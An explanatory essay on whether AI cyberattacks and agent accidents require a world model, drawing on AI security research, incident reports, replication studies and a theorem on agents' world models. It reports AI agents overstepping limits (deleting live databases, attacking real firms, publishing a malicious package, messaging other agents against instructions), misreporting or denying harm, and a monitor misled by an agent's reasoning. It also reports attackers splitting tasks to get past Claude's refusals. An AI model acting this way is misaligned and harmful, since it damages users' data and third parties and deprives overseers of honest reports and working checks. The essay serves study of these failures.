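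## Whether cyberattack requires understanding

Programs that understand nothing have been breaking into computers for decades, because most software, unlike a wary person, responds to the thousandth attempt exactly as it did to the first. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the internet, trying the same few ways in wherever it went. By the usual estimate, it reached about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then connected. It contained no information about who owned the computers or what they were for.

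The Morris worm did its harm through a misjudged rule, without stealing or deleting anything. The worm checked each machine for an existing copy of itself before installing, but Morris expected administrators to fake a copy as a defence, so he had the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. This was far too often, and machines filled up with copies until they could do little other work. Administrators noticed within hours. A program that could predict the effect of its own copying might have spread unnoticed for much longer.

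Fuzzing, which means feeding a program random input until it fails, is even simpler. Around the same time, the computer scientist Barton Miller and his students at the University of Wisconsin fed random characters to the Unix operating system's standard programs, and between a quarter and a third of them crashed or froze. A crash often marks a flaw that an attacker could use, so developers now fuzz their own software to find these flaws before attackers do.

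Testing a program with random input soon stops revealing anything new. Suppose a program rejects any file that does not begin with four particular bytes. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a random file gets through about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Modern fuzzers record which parts of the program each input reaches, then make small changes to the inputs that got furthest. If the program checks the four bytes one at a time, such a fuzzer needs only about 1,000 attempts on average, 256 for each byte. The fuzzer still has no information about what the file is for. Like natural selection, it keeps whatever has worked so far. It can do this only because the program's behaviour reveals partial success.

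### Cheap attempts and quick checks

Software suits trial and error because each attempt takes little effort, the attacker can usually check the result at once, and one success is enough. The attacker can also often practise on a private copy of the program, where failures alert nobody. That removes the main obstacle to learning an attack this way, at least for the part that can be practised on a copy.

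If each attempt works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With a success rate of 1 in 1,000, an attacker has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000 attempts. More generally, when the success rate *p* is small, a 95% chance takes about 3/*p* attempts. A system whose guesses are ten times as likely to succeed needs a tenth as many, and a system with worse guesses can compensate by making more of them. Understanding a program helps an attacker by raising *p*, but anything else that improves the guesses also raises it.

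The calculation fails if the attempts share a mistake, since 3,000 variations on an idea that cannot work have no more chance than one. It also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. Without a check, the attacker has 3,000 candidates, about three of which work, and no way to tell which. Published attack code has this problem. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks software flaws and their use by attackers, counted more than 14,000 attack programs for flaws catalogued in 2025, and much of the AI-generated code among them did not work or was fake.

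### What AI finds in software

AI systems guess far better than a fuzzer. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit flaws by itself in almost every piece of software Anthropic tried.

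In September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and it initially limited the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework reserved that level for models that could, for example, attack well-defended targets from start to finish when given only a goal. Two months before the Astra announcement, OpenAI models had inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

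People reported 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Google figures in Greig's *Google* (2026). The year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws.

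Few of the software flaws suspected by Anthropic's models are known to have been fixed. Anthropic (2026) reports on its public dashboard that by 2 November its models had produced 37,966 candidates in open-source software. *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% as real. The rate may be lower among the rest, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious. It had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, some without outside review, and knew of fixes for 629.

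VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results a staggering failure and counts only 217 fixes. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) explains why this count is lower than the figure of 629. The 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. He also points out that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws.

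VulnCheck's complaint about quality is harder to answer. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as low-severity and had yet to assess nine. Cornelißen also repeats a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, against 51.3% for maintainers. Claude seems much better at finding flaws than at judging how much they matter. A computer can confirm that a program crashes, but no quick test can settle whether the crash matters, because that depends on how people use the program and what an attacker could reach through it.

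Attackers use few of the flaws that anyone finds. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found evidence of real attacks using 14 of 1,061 flaws that AI tools had discovered, or 1.3%. This is reassuring about the present, but it is little evidence of what attackers could do with the same ability. Many people who run these tools report the flaws they find so that maintainers can fix them, whereas an attacker would keep them secret.

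For all flaws, the same report puts the ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly catalogued ones at 1.4%, down from 1.9% a year earlier. The ratio can fall simply because people are finding more flaws, and VulnCheck (2026) reports that the number exploited within 31 days of publication held steady at about 200. Google, which counts differently, found an increase. By the end of August, attackers had exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, compared with 127 for all of 2025. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI work out a flaw from its published fix than to have it discover a new one. A fix shows where to look, which raises *p* without requiring much insight from the attacker.

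### Weaknesses in cryptography

Trial and error seems least able to explain a discovery that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they say that tests of unreleased models led researchers at both companies to mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that internet security depends on. They say the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers and are not an immediate threat to the public.

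The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. Two days earlier, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, as Martin reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026). Johnson notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) that nobody has disclosed whether the weaknesses break any standard completely or only undermine some of the assumptions behind it.

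Because the methods are secret, the best evidence about how a model could do this comes from two results Anthropic published in July. The first concerns HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on it in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The second result is an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack but still far too slow to use. Neither result affects any system in use.

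Blind search could not have found these attacks. Mythos produced about a billion tokens while working on AES, enough for ten million messages of 100 tokens each. Even if 10^400 of the roughly 10^470 possible 100-token messages contained a useful idea, ten million random messages would have had about one chance in 10^63 of including any of them.

Anthropic describes a process that resembles research, in which its model Mythos read the published work, proposed hypotheses and tested them by calculation. Earlier researchers had shown that finding a certain kind of symmetry would permit an attack on HAWK, and Mythos found such a symmetry. One copy of the model had dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another pursued it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The person supervising them was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly advised on organising the work. With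 AES, the model at first maintained that no improvement was possible, and the researcher's few messages mainly told it to keep looking for something new.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), is impressed but notes that the HAWK attack involved no fundamentally new mathematics and instead applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone before. He thinks models can now understand existing results, combine them into new attacks and extend them, but are even better at producing results that look real but aren't. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it against a weakened version of the scheme. Nobody can run the AES attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

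Search and checking did contribute, but the model's knowledge of the subject had already narrowed the ideas it searched. The model also produced an explanation of why the attack on HAWK should work, and a test supported it, which is fairly good evidence of explanatory understanding within a small area. Green's experience suggests that this understanding ends abruptly outside that area. He compares working with these models to wading in a pond where the ground suddenly drops away.

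### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

Unlike a mathematical problem, a company's network changes while a model studies it, and someone may be watching. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which attackers used Claude against real networks. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

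Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from examining a network to breaking into it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. These figures measure effort, and ten minutes of human judgment may have mattered more than hours of routine work. The attackers had also built a program around Claude that tracked each operation and managed the move between phases.

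Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported login details that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check all its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Yet the attackers also benefited from hiding the campaign's purpose from Claude. They told it that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and divided the campaign into tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, so Claude would probably have been less useful to them if it had had a more accurate picture of the whole operation.

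This is one company's account of its own product, and models have improved a lot since. It is still useful because it describes both successes and failures in a real campaign, which benchmarks cannot do.

### When failures raise the alarm

Someone could accept all of this and still hold that a long intrusion against alert defenders needs a true picture of the target. The calculation with 3,000 attempts assumes that failures cost nothing. Suppose instead that defenders notice a fraction *d* of failed attempts, and shut the attacker out for good as soon as they notice one. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

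*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

Most intrusions also have several stages. The table shows the attacker's chances if defenders notice 1% of failures and every stage is equally hard.

| Chance that an attempt works | Chance of passing one stage | Chance of passing ten stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | About 1 in 26 billion |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 42% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 91% |

If nobody noticed failures, all three attackers would eventually pass all ten stages. If the defenders are even slightly alert, only the more accurate attackers have a realistic chance. To be that accurate, an attacker has to know which machines are on the network, what each password opens and which actions would look unusual to the staff, so it needs a world model that covers the defenders as well as their computers. Acting on an invented finding wastes an attempt that someone might notice.

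Attackers can improve their odds by trying many organisations. With a 9% chance at each of 30 targets, an attacker has a 94% chance of passing the first stage at one or more of them. That may be enough for a gang that will rob anyone. But if an attack has ten stages, the inaccurate attacker who tries 30 targets still has only about one chance in 860 million of completing all ten at any of them.

A better reply is that an agent can build its picture of the target as it goes. In one of the 2025 intrusions, Claude mapped the victim's whole internal network and identified the most important systems without human guidance. A quick test could also expose many of its mistakes, such as login details that didn't work. Anthropic detected the campaign from the sustained activity on its own service. An attacker running an openly available model on private computers would not have faced that obstacle.

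The strength of this reply depends on how well the target is defended. Some organisations plant false passwords in their own networks that set off an alarm when someone tries them. An agent that tests every password it finds will eventually try one of these. To avoid them, it has to predict which passwords a real employee would use.

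## Accidents by agents that misread their situation

An attacker's agent that misjudges a network will often fail, but an agent doing ordinary work can do serious damage through the same kind of mistake, because its owner has already given it access and nobody is trying to stop it. The deletion at PocketOS, dated 24 April 2026 in the AI Incident Database, is a useful example because both the customer and the hosting company published detailed accounts of it.

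### How PocketOS lost its data

The agent was Cursor, a coding program running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the service where developers can make changes without affecting customers. When it found login credentials that did not match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the hosting company. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It later quoted a rule from its instructions that forbade destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, unless the user asked for them. A person would probably have seen that the rule's purpose also applied to databases.

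To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a kind of password that programs use to send commands to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane says that his company had created this token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single command containing the token and the volume's ID, and the deletion took nine seconds.

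The agent wrongly guessed that its action would affect only the staging environment, where it would have done little harm. By its own account, it also did not look up which environment the volume belonged to, even though checking was easy and a mistake would be harmful.

Crane restored the newest backup he could find, which was three months old. He spent Saturday helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The payment system was still billing some newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

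Railway later restored the missing data. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for Railway, explains that the company keeps copies at another site in case of disaster, and that the agent's command had made the backups look unavailable. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but a program's command took effect at once. Railway has since given both the same delay, which protects customers whether or not an agent understands what it is deleting.

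### A code freeze and a lost instruction

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar accident from nine months earlier. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of a business called SaaStr. The user had declared a freeze on changes and had repeatedly told the agent to do nothing without permission. But the agent's task seemed to need a change to the database, and the agent had the credentials to make one. Afterwards it misreported what it had done.

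In another case, the agent lost its instruction altogether. A user of the personal assistant OpenClaw had told it to suggest emails to delete, without deleting any. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software running the model replaces the earlier part with a summary. The user's instruction disappeared when this happened, and the assistant went on to delete more than 200 emails.

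In some stories of this kind, an agent is blamed for something people did. News outlets reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University checked 253 reports of agent incidents against the most detailed sources they could access. They corrected 76 and found that two, including the television story, were contradicted by the sources.

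### When Claude attacked real organisations

In other cases, an agent had orders to attack and misjudged what it was attacking. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) discloses that three Claude models gained unauthorised access to systems at three real organisations, in incidents going back to April. Each model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and find hidden information. Each was told it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected.

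The models misread their targets in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It recognised the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and it downloaded user records and deleted an account. An unreleased research model decided it was inside a complete replica of the internet and mistook the machines around its target for other competitors' machines. It stopped when it later recognised a real company's name.

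In an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, and wait for a fictional company to install it. At first it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it later concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. It published the package, and fifteen real systems installed it before PyPI removed it. These systems seem to have belonged to security firms that test new packages, but Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

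In July, Anthropic said that the models had believed their targets were simulated, and treated the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It withdrew that judgment in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), conceding that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed from what the model wrote. The assessment also adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, and finds two faults in the models: biased reasoning about whether a target was real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

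The evidence for bias comes from a test in which researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the computer output from the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly called the output real in only 1% of its steps. Part of this gap may arise because the researchers asked the copies directly, whereas nothing in the exercise raised the question. Still, the model could evidently recognise output from a real system.

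Researchers at Anthropic also edited the text leading up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, then reran the model from there. When they added signs that the system was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. It gave up its original way of publishing the package only when the output included an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet.

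Extra proof that the company was real made no difference to Opus 4.7, since the model already treated it as real. A notice that access was not permitted cut its rate of action against the company from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining action was only reading. Opus 4.7 seems to have been mistaken about permission, and correcting the mistake mostly fixed its behaviour. With Mythos 5, better evidence changed the model's written statements much more than its actions.

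Newer models make the same mistake less often. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case.

### Rebuilding accidents without the hazard

A single accident is weak evidence of what caused it, because the agent might have done the same damage for some other reason. In a project called ROGUE-AI, Wang and colleagues recreated reported incidents offline to test the causes named in the reports. Each replication has two versions. One contains the hazard, which is a feature of the surroundings that makes an otherwise ordinary action harmful, and the other is a matched control without it.

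In the version based on the Replit deletion, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search function during a freeze on changes. Running the project's tests is a normal way to check a fix, but here the tests recreate a table in the live database and wipe 1,206 records. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database. Everything else stays the same, so the effect of the hazard on a given model is

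P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it).

A program inspects the files and records at the end of each run to determine whether harm occurred, and it does not use the agent's own report of what it did.

The project produced 108 replications of 96 incidents. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek attempted each version three times. Each model caused harm in between 18% and 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. The hazards therefore accounted for nearly all the harm in these experiments.

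ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of its 108 replications, but the five current models caused harm at least once in only 57 (53%). Older or weaker models reproduced the harm in another 23 without any changes to the setup, which suggests that current models no longer make those mistakes. A further 16 reproduced it only after changes, such as allowing the agent more steps or adding a detail that the report had left out. The remaining 12 never reproduced it.

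Of the 72 incidents that harmed someone outside a test, 62 had no attacker, whereas 88 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products involved one. Agents most often caused harm by acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or account (23 incidents), or by taking a drastic step that would normally need someone's approval (21). In another 10, they went beyond the limits of their task. These counts cover only publicly reported incidents, so dramatic ones are probably over-represented.

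Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between the five models explained only 2%. This suggests that an agent's surroundings matter more than the choice among current models. The five models were from around the same time, so the result doesn't rule out that better models would help. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, caused harm in 12% of runs on the 63 replications it could attempt, compared with 15% to 35% for the other models on the same replications.

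Sonnet 5.5 also avoided a mistake that most earlier models had made. Apple's iCloud can store a document online and leave an empty placeholder on the computer. An agent asked to reorganise such documents copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. In the replication, two commercial coding agents running earlier models made this mistake every time.

### What a warning changes

The researchers then tried to find out why agents miss hazards. For each model, they took the 7 to 11 replications it failed most reliably, changed one thing at a time and reran them. Some changes added a note after every output the agent read.

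| Change | Runs with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Note of the same length that does not mention the hazard | 83% to 98% |
| Rule repeated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| Note that states the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| Note that states the hazard and its consequence | 1 run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at most 62% for the others |
| Safe method available, but not mentioned in the task | 67% to 100% |
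| Safe method named in the task | 17% to 60% |

Telling the agents about the hazard helped a little, but Sonnet 4.6 still caused harm in 58% of runs. Also telling them the consequence almost eliminated the harm. This suggests that they had failed to infer the consequence from the hazard, rather than merely lacking information. An agent may read that the tests use the live database without working out that running them will destroy customers' records.

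The transcripts of two of the models support this. In 64 of 164 harmful runs, the agent had already read something that revealed the hazard, such as a list of files with a size of zero, but did not name the hazard before acting. In 15 of those runs, it quoted the evidence without treating it as a risk.

But stating a consequence also makes a note more alarming, and that tone might have made the agent more cautious without improving its understanding of the situation. The neutral note rules out an effect of length but not of tone. One could separate the two explanations by adding an equally serious-sounding note about something irrelevant to the task.

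A model can miss an inference that it is capable of making, as a careless person might. Mythos 5 could recognise real systems when a researcher asked about them, but it mostly failed to do so in the middle of a task.

In some runs, even stating the consequence made little difference. The researchers went back to 208 harmful runs, stopped each one just before the harmful step and had the model choose again, with and without various edits. In 22 of DeepSeek's 49 runs and 15 of Gemini's 49, the model kept choosing the harmful step, and no edit, including a warning immediately before the step, cut the harm by half. One of OpenAI's models did not do this in any of its 34 runs.

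The accidents do not all have the same cause. In 53 of the 208 runs, a warning at either of two points halved the harm, so the agent had probably missed the hazard. In 63 runs, removing the task's request for the harmful step or the pressure to take it helped instead. A better world model would help an agent that misreads its situation because it lacks information or misses an inference, but not one that already predicts the outcome correctly and acts the same way regardless.

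The timing of a warning also matters, but the better timing differed between two tests. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were part of its task, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier. In ROGUE-AI, an early warning worked where a late one failed in 19 of the 208 runs, and the reverse happened in 6.

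Some protections work without the agent noticing anything. When a simulated user had to approve actions, none of the five models caused harm in any of its 27 runs. The drawback was that one model finished its task in only 7 of its runs.

### Would a person have made the same mistake?

Abdelwahab thinks people are better at avoiding such accidents because they know that staging and live systems are different even when the software treats them alike, whereas an agent's model of the difference may be wrong. He adds that people stop and ask for help when they notice a mistake, while an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse.

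He gives no data, and there are clear counterexamples. Crane did not know what his own token could do, and without that mistake the agent could not have used it to delete the volume. At Knight Capital, staff trying to fix the runaway trading software removed the new code from the servers that were working properly. People also misjudge rare situations, which a competent worker or agent may never have had reason to learn about.

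ROGUE-AI did not test people, so nobody knows how many engineers would have run the tests that wiped the database. But it shows how consistently a model can fail. The researchers ran 15 of the replications about 30 more times each with one OpenAI model. In one, the model ran a clean-up script all 30 times, deleting files from the user's home directory. In several others, it never caused harm. Only 14 of the 208 harmful runs were slips that the model seldom repeated.

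A company with 30 engineers could expect at least one of them to question a faulty script. If it uses 30 copies of one model instead, they may all miss the same problem. But because the mistake is consistent, a developer can find it by testing the model before release, which is much harder to do for occasional human lapses.

### Mistakes and harm as a means

Some agents that misread their situation cause harm through deliberate actions. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, distinguish ordinary mistakes from harmful actions that an agent deliberately works towards. An agent makes an ordinary mistake if it knows that the user wants to keep a file but clicks "Delete" instead of "Save". In their main example of a deliberate action, a user asks for an account with restricted access, and the agent wrongly concludes that this requires password login for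 the whole machine. It switches password login on deliberately, which weakens the machine's security.

To find such cases, Jones and colleagues built a program that slightly rewords harmless requests until an agent does something unsafe. With the model Claude 4.5 Haiku, it succeeded in up to 72.5% of the operating-system scenarios. This shows that a harmless request can lead to harm, but not how often that happens in ordinary use, because the program searched for wordings that led to unsafe behavior.

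An agent can also act deliberately without aiming at the harm that follows. The agent at PocketOS meant to delete a volume, but the loss of live data was a side effect. Harm is a side effect rather than a means if the plan would have worked without it. The PocketOS agent's plan would have worked just as well if the volume had held only test data. In ROGUE-AI's version of the Replit accident, the agent can fix the search function equally well in the control, where no records disappear.

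Mythos 5 intended its package for the fictional company, so the first effects on real security firms were a side effect. But it then used credentials leaked by one firm's system to enter that firm's database in search of the flag, so this unauthorised access was a means to its goal. Warning an agent about consequences should help most with side effects, because an agent that breaks into a system on purpose already knows that it will get in. In that case, a warning helps only if the agent is also disposed to avoid harming the owner.

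OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 in a similar way, after agents with an impossible test task began looking for a way to cheat. About 700 agents joined the attack. Wang and colleagues reproduced only the first step, in which agents start to coordinate. When a line in the settings mentioned a message board, 11 of 35 agents with an impossible task used the board to ask for help. In a variant that forbade messages to other workers, 39 of 50 agents sent them anyway. Harm that serves an agent's goal is more worrying than harm that is a side effect, because the agent may look for another route if the first one fails. However, many separate accidents could also add up to something serious.

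Agents' own explanations are poor evidence of which kind of harm they caused. In ROGUE-AI, Gemini's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs. When asked directly, Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its answers that it had permission to attack the real company. When researchers asked who had given that permission, it always conceded that nobody had. Jones and colleagues use an agent's written reasoning to identify deliberate harm, though they acknowledge it is an imperfect guide.

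An agent's written reasoning can also mislead a system meant to catch it. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to an AI monitor designed to detect sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it misjudged them as harmless based on the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

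## Whether long plans require a world model

If an agent's written reasoning is a poor guide to what it can predict, its choices may be a better one, though an agent might act well without predicting very much. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued against giving robots a detailed internal description of their surroundings, because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and leaves nothing out, so a robot can look at it instead, provided it looks in the right way and often enough.

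Brooks's laboratory built robots on this principle. Two toy cars called Tom and Jerry each had four sensors that detected only whether something was near, and the whole program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. One layer of the program made the car avoid obstacles, another made it wander, and another drew it towards moving objects. Together the layers made each car chase things while staying slightly back from them, although no single layer was written to do that.

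Even these robots had some internal representations. An earlier robot, Allen, treated each sonar echo as a force pushing it away. *Intelligence without Representation*, a history of the idea, quotes a later passage in which Brooks wrote that critics often faulted one of his papers for advocating no representation at all.

Looking works well for a robot that can turn away as soon as it senses a wall, but less well when an action has large effects that appear only afterwards. The agent at PocketOS could have looked up which environment its volume belonged to, but it could not observe the result of a deletion beforehand and needed to predict it.

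### Environments, goals and failure rates

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of long tasks, its choices contain an accurate model of what its actions do.

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states. In each state the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a next state with fixed probabilities. Suppose an agent looks after a server that is either running or down, and let *P* be the probability that the server is running one step after the agent restarts it. A world model here is a set of estimates of all probabilities like *P*. The term is usually used less precisely, and Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people also apply it to video generators, simulators and even systems that only choose actions.

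A goal is a series of sub-goals that the agent has to reach in order, and its depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals. Each sub-goal is a certain state or action that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. Depth does not depend on how long the sub-goals take, so "eventually reach the kitchen" has a depth of one, however far away the kitchen is.

Some goals can be met in more than one way. Richens and colleagues imagine a maintenance robot that succeeds if it either repairs a machine through a fixed series of steps or finds an engineer and raises the alarm. To choose well, the robot has to weigh the difficulty of the repair against its chance of finding an engineer.

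The failure rate, *δ*, measures the agent against the best possible one. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 achieves each goal at least 90% as often as the best possible one would. If the best possible agent would complete a certain repair 60% of the time, this agent completes it at least 54% of the time.

Now suppose an agent's failure rate is at most *δ* on every goal up to depth *n*, where *n* is more than one. Anyone who can find out what the agent would do when given each goal can then calculate an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

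√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

They don't need to look inside the agent or observe the environment.

| True probability *P* | Depth *n* | Failure rate *δ* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 501 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

The deeper an agent's goals, the more accurate its model has to be. If the goals are deep enough, even an agent that often fails needs an accurate model. For example, an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, but does so on every goal of depth 501, must have an estimate within 0.10 of the truth.

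The error in the last row is only 0.002, but that is twice the probability itself, so the agent might act exactly as if the event could never happen. If a restart corrupts the server's data once in a thousand times, for example, an agent could meet this standard at depth 501 without having learned of the risk. The theorem would guarantee an estimate within half of the true probability only if the agent did equally well on goals of depth about 8,900.

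### Reading a model from an agent's bets

In the proof, the agent must choose between two bets. Suppose *P* is 0.7 and the goal involves trying to restart the server ten times, taking it down again after each success. The agent can bet that the restart will work at most *k* times, or that it will work more than *k* times. Its first action commits it to one bet, and it achieves the goal only if that bet comes true.

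| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

The best possible agent always takes the more likely bet, so it bets on "more than *k*" until *k* reaches 7, then switches. An observer who asks about each *k* in turn will see the switch at 7, divide 7 by ten and estimate *P* at 0.7, even if they have never seen a server.

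An imperfect agent may switch in a slightly different place. With a failure rate of 0.5, it can take any bet that has at least half the chance of the better one, so it might switch at 6, 7 or 8. The observer's estimate could then be from 0.6 to 0.8. More attempts narrow this range, because the share of successes in a long series is more likely to be close to *P*. Each attempt uses two sub-goals, and the opening action uses one more, so goals of depth 51 allow 25 attempts and goals of depth 501 allow 250.

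The procedure is also useful when the agent is wrong. If the agent consistently bets as though *P* were 0.9, the observer recovers 0.9 as its expectation. Someone who knew the true value of *P* could then find the mistake before the agent acted on it.

Brooks's strategy fails here because the agent has to bet before it has restarted the server even once. If it could try a few restarts first, it could begin with no information about *P* and still bet well. The theorem therefore concerns agents that succeed without practising the task. An agent that learns as it goes can do without some of the model, as long as it can make enough attempts. An attacker with a private copy of a program can make thousands, but an intruder in a closely watched network may get only one. Richens and colleagues make a related point about domains too complicated to model in advance. Agents there will have to learn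 during the task, and they can learn only as fast as they see the results of their actions.

The "good regulator" theorem of 1970 supposedly showed something similar, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that a "model" in that theorem can be a rule that takes the same action in every state. Such a rule predicts nothing, whereas an observer can recover the actual probabilities from the bets.

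They tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. Even so, the method recovered fairly accurate models. With goals up to depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 random steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000.

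This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the method on real agents, which also succeed at some things and fail at others. But the researchers had built these agents around an explicit world model, which the agents used to calculate each choice, so the method found a model that was already known to be there. The experiment is not evidence that an agent built differently would develop one, and only the proof supports that claim.

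### Agents that want immediate results

Depth matters because an agent that cares only about the next step can do without a world model. If its only goal is for the server to be running one step from now, it only needs to know that restarting is more likely to work than waiting. It would make the same choice if the chances were 2% and 1%, or 99% and 50%. In their second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that the size of any probability can't be inferred from the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind. Those choices are always compatible with a world in which every action has the same effects, where *P* could be anything from zero to one.

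Brooks's toy cars were close to this kind of agent, as are several systems that have done harm without understanding. The Morris worm tried the same few ways into each machine it reached. Knight Capital's software sent millions of orders without needing to predict their effects. A system like this can run for months and do great damage without ever planning in any depth.

The second theorem therefore limits what a sceptic can conclude from a missing world model. The lack of one may rule out long plans, but it doesn't rule out a long series of short-sighted actions whose effects add up.

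### Agents that guess, forget or see only part of the world

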